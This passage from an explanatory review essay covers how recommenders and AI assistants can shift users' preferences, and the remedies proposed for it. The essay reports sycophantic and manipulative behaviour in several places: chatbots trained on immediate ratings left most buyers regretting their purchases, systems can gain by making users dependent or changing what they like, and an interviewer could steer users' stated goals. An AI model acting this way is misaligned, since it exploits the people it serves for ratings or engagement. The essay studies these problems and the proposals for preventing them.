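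They then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about products and decided whether to buy. After rating the service, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the product. The value of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 scored 0.8.

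| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, and it comes from people who were not involved in the training.

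This task made hindsight easy, however, because the researchers assigned each person's requirement, and one fact revealed a few minutes later settled whether the purchase had met it. If Alice asks whether to leave her job, the simulator has to predict years of her life. Liang and colleagues say that such complex cases will need more adaptive simulations. Their theory also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what the user will want when they look back.

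Training on hindsight ratings reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a standard test where lower scores are better, a model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

### Surveys, return visits and forecasts

A company can survey users a month later instead of simulating the future, but the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose 700 of an assistant's users are glad of its advice and 300 regret it. If 30 percent of the glad users answer and only 10 percent of the others do, the company gets 210 favorable answers and 30 unfavorable ones, so 88 percent are favorable. An assistant trained to raise this percentage could do so by driving unhappy users away.

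Few people answer, so the company would probably train a model to predict the answers and then optimize for the predictions. That adds the problem Meta had with hearts, where the chatbot learned to give replies that scored well for the wrong reason.

Return visits are easier to record. Agarwal and colleagues use them to estimate what is useful to a person, as described earlier, but their model also shows why counting visits isn't enough. After each session, the rate of further visits rises by

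$$\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 s} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 s},$$

where $s$ is the time since the session. The term with $\alpha_1$ comes from impulse and fades quickly, while the term with $\alpha_2$ comes from usefulness and fades slowly. Adding up the effect over all later times gives $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ extra visits per session.

Suppose one feed has $\alpha_1 = 0.4$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, and another has these values reversed. On either feed, each session leads directly to half an extra visit on average. If Alice would visit 0.3 times a day without this effect, she visits 0.6 times a day with it. Only the timing of her visits shows which feed is useful to her. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend items by estimated usefulness, and they warn that a platform trying to maximize daily users might use impulsive content to do so. But as noted earlier, dependence can look like usefulness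 even in their estimate.

Companies often can't wait for return visits either. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. To estimate what a change's effect will be after six months, some platforms use a surrogate index. Using data on past users whose later activity is known, they fit a formula that predicts this activity from early behavior, then apply it to both groups in a new experiment. The difference between the two groups' predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

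*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know a person's early measurements, also knowing which version they used doesn't help us predict the long-term outcome. Comparability means that early and late behavior are related in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. An assistant that slowly made people dependent without affecting their first-week measurements would violate surrogacy.

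Optimizing the index can also make it a worse predictor. Suppose people who save many articles tend to stay on a platform, mostly because they have a lot of free time. If engineers enlarge the save button, saves and predicted activity both rise, but users have no more free time than before and may not stay longer. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which forecasts from ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. *Impatient Bandits*, a 2025 paper on recommending for the long term, treats early outcomes as imperfect indicators of the later outcome, not as substitutes for it.

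The experts thought that short-term results usually point in the right direction. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But they named content quality as one of the exceptions, which matters a great deal for drift. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months.

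These results come from deployed systems, so they are stronger evidence than a company's statement that it cares about the long term. They show that a platform can reduce its later engagement by pursuing engagement now. The outcomes measured were activity and watch time, so the results don't establish whether the people who stayed endorsed their use of the platform. Better forecasts of activity and watch time would help a company serve its own long-term interests, which only partly overlap with Alice's.

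### Removing the gain from changing the user

If a dependent user can make almost any signal look good, developers could try to avoid rewarding the system for making users dependent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from the idea of "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to write a good reward for and that deliberate influence can easily harm. Its main example is a user's preferences.

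They illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. A path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates its reward as if pushing would not move the person. In that calculation the short path stays blocked even if the agent pushes, so it takes the long path and earns 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

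For a recommender, let $Z_a$ be how the user's preferences would develop after action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ how they would develop after some default action $\bar a$. An ordinary system picks the action with the highest expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$. A path-specific system maximizes

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

so it still counts the clicks that $a$ brings, but not those it would gain by changing what the user likes. The designer can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how preferences normally change, or by freezing them at their current values.

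When Bob's preferences are frozen at his initial skepticism, pushing conspiracy theories at all ten steps scores −1,000 instead of 800. Doing nothing still scores 100, so the system does nothing. The system recalculates from Bob's current preferences at each decision, so if a friend converts him, it will follow his new preferences. This avoids the lock-in that initial reward can cause, but it also means the system will keep showing Bob conspiracy theories once he wants them.

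Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time. Preferences still changed, because seeing an item made the simulated users like it slightly more, so even a random recommender changed their preferences. The method removes the system's incentive to change people's preferences but doesn't stop it from changing them as a side effect, so it is safe only if those preferences are stable enough to withstand unintended influence. A shift penalty, by contrast, applies to a change whether or not the system gains from it.

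The researchers treated only preferences as delicate, not users' loyalty to the site, because they think building loyalty through good service is fine. A companion app can also build loyalty by making people dependent. To prevent that, its designers would have to treat attachment as delicate too, but then the app would get no credit for keeping people by serving them well.

The method gives up good influence along with bad. Diana's trainer would judge every nudge by the scores she gives when tired, and would never get her to exercise. Likewise, if the designers of the ADAPT trial treated enjoyment of exercise as delicate, their algorithm would get no credit for increasing it.

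It is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Calculating the objective over several steps requires knowing how Alice would respond to one feed if her tastes had developed under another, and no experiment can put her in both situations at once. A company would have to trust a model of how users change, like the one Carroll and colleagues trained.

### Two calls for long-horizon alignment

Each method above requires someone to specify which outcomes matter. Two position papers from 2026 try to specify them for AI assistants, but neither tests a training method.

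In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They ask developers to consider four parts of well-being: thinking and learning, relationships, emotional life, and a person's identity and sense of agency. For example, they cite a yearlong study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. Ratings given after each answer would probably have recorded only the productivity gain.

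They want developers to turn such long-term studies into training objectives and evaluations, and they reject retention as a measure of well-being. They acknowledge that diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to run at scale, and that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behavior.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every provider of language models offer at least one optional mode optimized for long-term well-being. Users who opted in would answer questions days or weeks later about regret or progress toward their goals, and studies could add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The answers would first be used to evaluate the model, and would be used to train it only after researchers had validated them.

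The paper describes three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Features of a single answer** that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features predict good outcomes.
- **A model that forecasts the outcome** from part of a conversation. If the forecast probability of a good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after an answer, that answer earns 0.2. These gains and losses add up to the overall change in the forecast, so training gets feedback on every turn without waiting for the end.
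- **Comparisons of whole histories**, which favor conversations that ended in less regret. Someone has to follow the users for long enough to find out.

The forecast makes a distant goal easier to learn, but as Anderson and colleagues point out, developers still have to choose the goal. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose each reassuring answer adds 2 points of comfort tonight and takes away 1 point of clarity a month later. The assistant should then reassure the user every time if a point of clarity counts less than twice as much as a point of comfort, and never if it counts more than twice as much. Neither paper says how to set that weight, how long to wait before measuring, or what to do when a user's relationships improve while their work suffers.

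Anderson and colleagues respond to the criticism that the mode is paternalistic by making it optional and letting users overrule the assistant's objections. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. An optional mode also can't protect users who never choose it, and those who most enjoy being agreed with may be the least likely to choose it.

Denton and colleagues work at Google, but their paper doesn't commit the company to anything. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but that promise isn't evidence that the weight changed or that users benefited. Anderson and colleagues ask providers to disclose what each mode optimizes and to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update. Outsiders could then check whether a promise like this had changed how the assistant behaves.

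## Letting users state, inspect and correct what the system learns

A company may never offer a mode that optimizes for long-term well-being, but Alice can still try to change what its system learns about her, for example by choosing carefully what she clicks. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, by Ali Shirali, shows when this is worth the effort.

### Training a feed by refusing

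Shirali's model has two kinds of item, one more tempting than the other. The more tempting items hold every user's attention longer, and some users also value them most, while others get more from the less tempting items. As in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has two systems. System 2 determines whether she starts an item, and system 1 determines how long she stays. The algorithm maximizes engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type each time she accepts or refuses an item.

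In one of Shirali's examples, someone opens a music app at work to hear calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer's music 8, but the singer keeps her listening twice as long. Most of the app's users want the singer, so the app offers the singer first.

If she accepts, she gets 8 every time, and the app has no reason to change. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but the refusal reveals her type, because users who want the singer never refuse. After that she gets 10 every time. Refusing costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on each later item, so she needs four later items to break even. In general, if $r_b$ is the value of the better item and $r_a$ the value of the tempting one, refusing pays only if the number of items she plans for is greater than

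$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

Here the critical horizon is 10/2 = 5 items. A user who plans fewer than 5 items ahead does best over that span by accepting the singer every time, so the algorithm steers her. If the singer's music were worth 9.5, she would have to plan more than 20 items ahead to resist, though she would also lose less by accepting it.

Now suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and clicking it takes her 1 unit of effort. The click reveals her type, so she no longer has to refuse the singer every time. She can accept just under half the time, because at that rate the app still gets more listening from calm music. This saves her about 4 of the 8 she was sacrificing. With the click, her total sacrifice is 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, which she recovers in 2.5 later items, so the critical horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. The button would not help if clicking it took 4 or more units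 of effort.

The model assumes the algorithm starts with correct information about how each type of user behaves, so one signal can be enough, but a real app might need many. Shirali notes that the same person may want to hear the singer while relaxing that evening, so an app that treated her click as permanent could be wrong within hours.

### Buttons people don't find

YouTube's "Not interested" button is much like the one in the model. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested it with simulated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking the button on homepage recommendations removed 88 percent of the unwanted ones on average. Watching and clicking both had little effect on the recommendations shown during a video.

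But 44 percent of the people in the study didn't know the button existed. In interviews for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), most users said they "do nothing" about recommendations they don't want. The button may also remove content for good even when the user's disinterest was temporary, according to *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024).

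### Describing a feed in words

A button lets Alice show that she dislikes a post, and language models let her explain why. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like, then built each feed from posts on the social network Bluesky. Each person also made a second version, either by answering a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone or by writing a new description with guidance on the same points.

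Among people who did the interview, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed, 29 percent preferred the feed from their first description, and 23 percent had no preference. They liked 56 percent of the posts in the interview feed and 50 percent in the first feed. Written guidance made little difference, with 33 percent preferring the second feed and 28 percent the first. So the interviewer's questions helped, as with one person who had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer until the interviewer asked which sports.

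People still disliked 22 percent of the posts in the interview feeds, and some found these feeds repetitive. Participants may also have guessed which feed they had worked harder on. The study lasted one session, so it can't show whether anyone would want the same feed a month later.

People may not use such controls while reading. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) gave ten people several ways to adjust a Bluesky feed. When all of these were available, nine people used the simple buttons on each post, and only four wrote a request in ordinary language. The system misread some of the button presses. When one participant asked to see fewer posts in a language they couldn't read, it recorded a dislike of art and design. Six participants wanted more variety or balance, but no control let them ask for it directly.

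Companies also decide what users can ask for through these controls. Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reported that users couldn't use them to see more from the accounts they follow. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, wrote that further tests that month also didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

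### Reviews, goals and delays

Goyal and colleagues built a system that keeps a list of preferences users can read and edit. Seven of the ten participants expected to press the buttons constantly but open the list only every week or two. One predicted that their quick reactions would spoil the feed and that they would use the list to repair it. The researchers call this accumulated repair work "preference debt". They suggest labeling each entry with its source and age, letting temporary entries expire, and flagging conflicting entries. Preventing bad entries would also save some of this work, as the tests of agent memory suggested.

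The system can check these reactions against a goal the user set in advance. If Alice has said that she wants to eat well, an assistant can treat a burger order as a lapse, or at least ask about it. But she can cancel the goal that same evening, while she is tired, unless she has to wait a day, as proposed earlier.

Suppose a user asks the system to cancel her diet rule 20 times a year because she is tired and once because her doctor has relaxed her diet. If the system cancels immediately, she loses the rule on the first tired evening. If she has to confirm the next day, and confirms only two of the 20 requests she made when tired, the other 18 lapse and the change based on her doctor's advice takes effect a day late. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure how many requests people confirm. The system should still cancel immediately in some cases, such as when following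 the rule would endanger her health.

The closest field evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues' test of an app-limit tool, which shows that some people will choose to limit their own later app use. It doesn't show how long a delay an AI assistant should impose, or whether people would endorse the delay afterwards.

### A changed mind or a passing mood

A delay works only when Alice makes an explicit request. More often, an assistant has to interpret hints. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the example of a user who says she prefers savory food, later mentions exploring bakeries, and eventually says she now enjoys something sweet. Her preference for savory food is established, then uncertain, then revised.

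The researchers showed people 500 such dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. Three people judged each dialogue. The table shows how often they chose each strategy.

| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
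| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switches to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Even after a user revised a preference, people chose an immediate switch only about a quarter of the time. They mostly preferred a reply that asked, checked or kept options open. But they were judging other people's conversations, and someone who has just announced a new taste may find it tiresome to confirm it.

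Eight language models relied too much on users' old preferences. They acted mainly on the old preference in 59 percent of replies when that preference was uncertain and in 52 percent when it had been revised. The models could usually recognize a suitable reply among four options, and when told which strategy to use, they used it 95 percent of the time, but they had difficulty choosing a strategy unaided. Prompts that explained the strategies tended to make the models more cautious in all situations, including when nothing had changed. Training four small models by rewarding them for matching the strategy to the state of the evidence worked better, raising the share of suitable replies from 48 to 65.5 percent. Developers have since replaced some of the larger models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

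Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, make updating a separate decision. Their system, CORE, estimates whether a new remark is relevant to a stored preference, how ambiguous it is, and how much it conflicts with what the system already believes. It then commits the remark to the profile, defers a decision because the evidence is unresolved, or ignores the remark as irrelevant or explicitly temporary. It also decides whether to answer or ask a clarifying question. The update rule is

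$$b_{\text{new}}(v) \propto b_{\text{old}}(v)\,e^{g\,\Delta(v)}.$$

Here $b(v)$ is the probability that the user has preference $v$, and $\Delta(v)$ is how strongly the latest remark supports it. The gate $g$ is 0 if the system defers or ignores the remark, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the system assigns an 80 percent probability to Alice wanting a strict diet and 20 percent to her having relaxed it. On three tired evenings she asks for a burger, and each request raises the log-odds of "relaxed" by 1. A system that always updates fully ends up with an 83 percent probability that she has relaxed her diet. If CORE defers or ignores the evidence from all three requests, the probability stays at 20 percent. When Alice says plainly that she now has a burger every Friday, CORE can commit the change at once.

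In tests, CORE accepted clear, lasting changes immediately and waited for the user to confirm tentative ones. It wrongly stored 11.6 percent of unresolved conflicting remarks when it already had an established preference. When such remarks came before any preference was established, it wrongly stored 20.9 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for a strong competitor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be slow to adapt to real changes that people express weakly, and that controlled tests can't fully represent long-term use.

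They use "persona drift" to mean that the stored profile moves away from the user's established preferences, which is closer to misreading than to drift in the sense used here. Like Kim and Kim's system, neither method checks what caused a change, so both would support updating Alice's profile even if an assistant had soothed her into giving up her diet. To treat that change differently, the system would need a record of what it had said to her beforehand.

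### The right to a feed without a profile

European law gives users the blunter option of doing without the profile. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must offer a version of their recommender system that isn't based on profiling. The category covers services that about 10 percent of the EU population visit each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to it in August 2026. Article 38 concerns recommender systems, so it isn't clear how far it would apply to an assistant's memory profile.

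A platform can give users a setting that barely changes what they are recommended. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares audits of a related duty to let users change their recommender settings. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after a change. Meta's auditors reported checking that users could easily find and change the setting, which doesn't establish how much the feed changes. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom says in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that it took Meta to court over users' right to choose their timeline, won twice, and then spent months checking whether the company was complying.

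There seem to be no public figures on how many Europeans choose a feed without profiling. About a quarter of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' X experiment were already using the chronological feed, but all participants were active users of that one platform. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports Adam Mosseri's statement that a chronological feed can cut engagement by up to 50 percent and sharply lowers satisfaction, partly because brands and publishers fill it. Mosseri was objecting to an Australian proposal that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

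Constantin points out that the fall in engagement isn't evidence of harm, since the bill's supporters want users to spend less time on the platform. The fall in satisfaction is better evidence, though it comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. Switching also doesn't unfollow any accounts that the user followed because of the algorithm.

Regulators can also target the design itself, which doesn't depend on each user finding a setting. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports a preliminary EU finding that features of Instagram and Facebook encourage addictive use.

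### Who does the work, and who suggests the goals

Controls can shift work from the company to its users. Five of the ten people in the PILOT study said curating a feed was incompatible with their reasons for opening one. Goyal and colleagues also cite *Bonsai* (2025), whose participants valued the transparency of a feed built from their own written goals but found building it more effortful than ordinary use. The interviews that Popowski and colleagues tested were less frustrating than guided writing, but participants were paid for about 40 minutes of their time. In PRISM-X, people considered it more acceptable for an assistant to ask for their preferences than to infer them, but answering such questions every month takes more effort than approving of them. A good default therefore matters most for people who never open the settings.

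The preferences people do write down may also be a poor guide, as the initial survey in the PEARL trial was. Someone setting up a feed at noon may ask for research papers and then avoid them all evening.

The way a system asks can also shape the answer. Participants in the feed interviews often adopted the language model's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. They also rated the feeds built from their own first descriptions lower than people given only written guidance rated theirs, perhaps because the short interview had raised their standards. An interviewer trained to increase engagement could suggest whatever topics hold attention longest, and the platform would record the copied answers as stated preferences. One safeguard is to ask an open question before offering any suggestions, keep that first answer, and ask again some weeks later without showing what the person said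 before.
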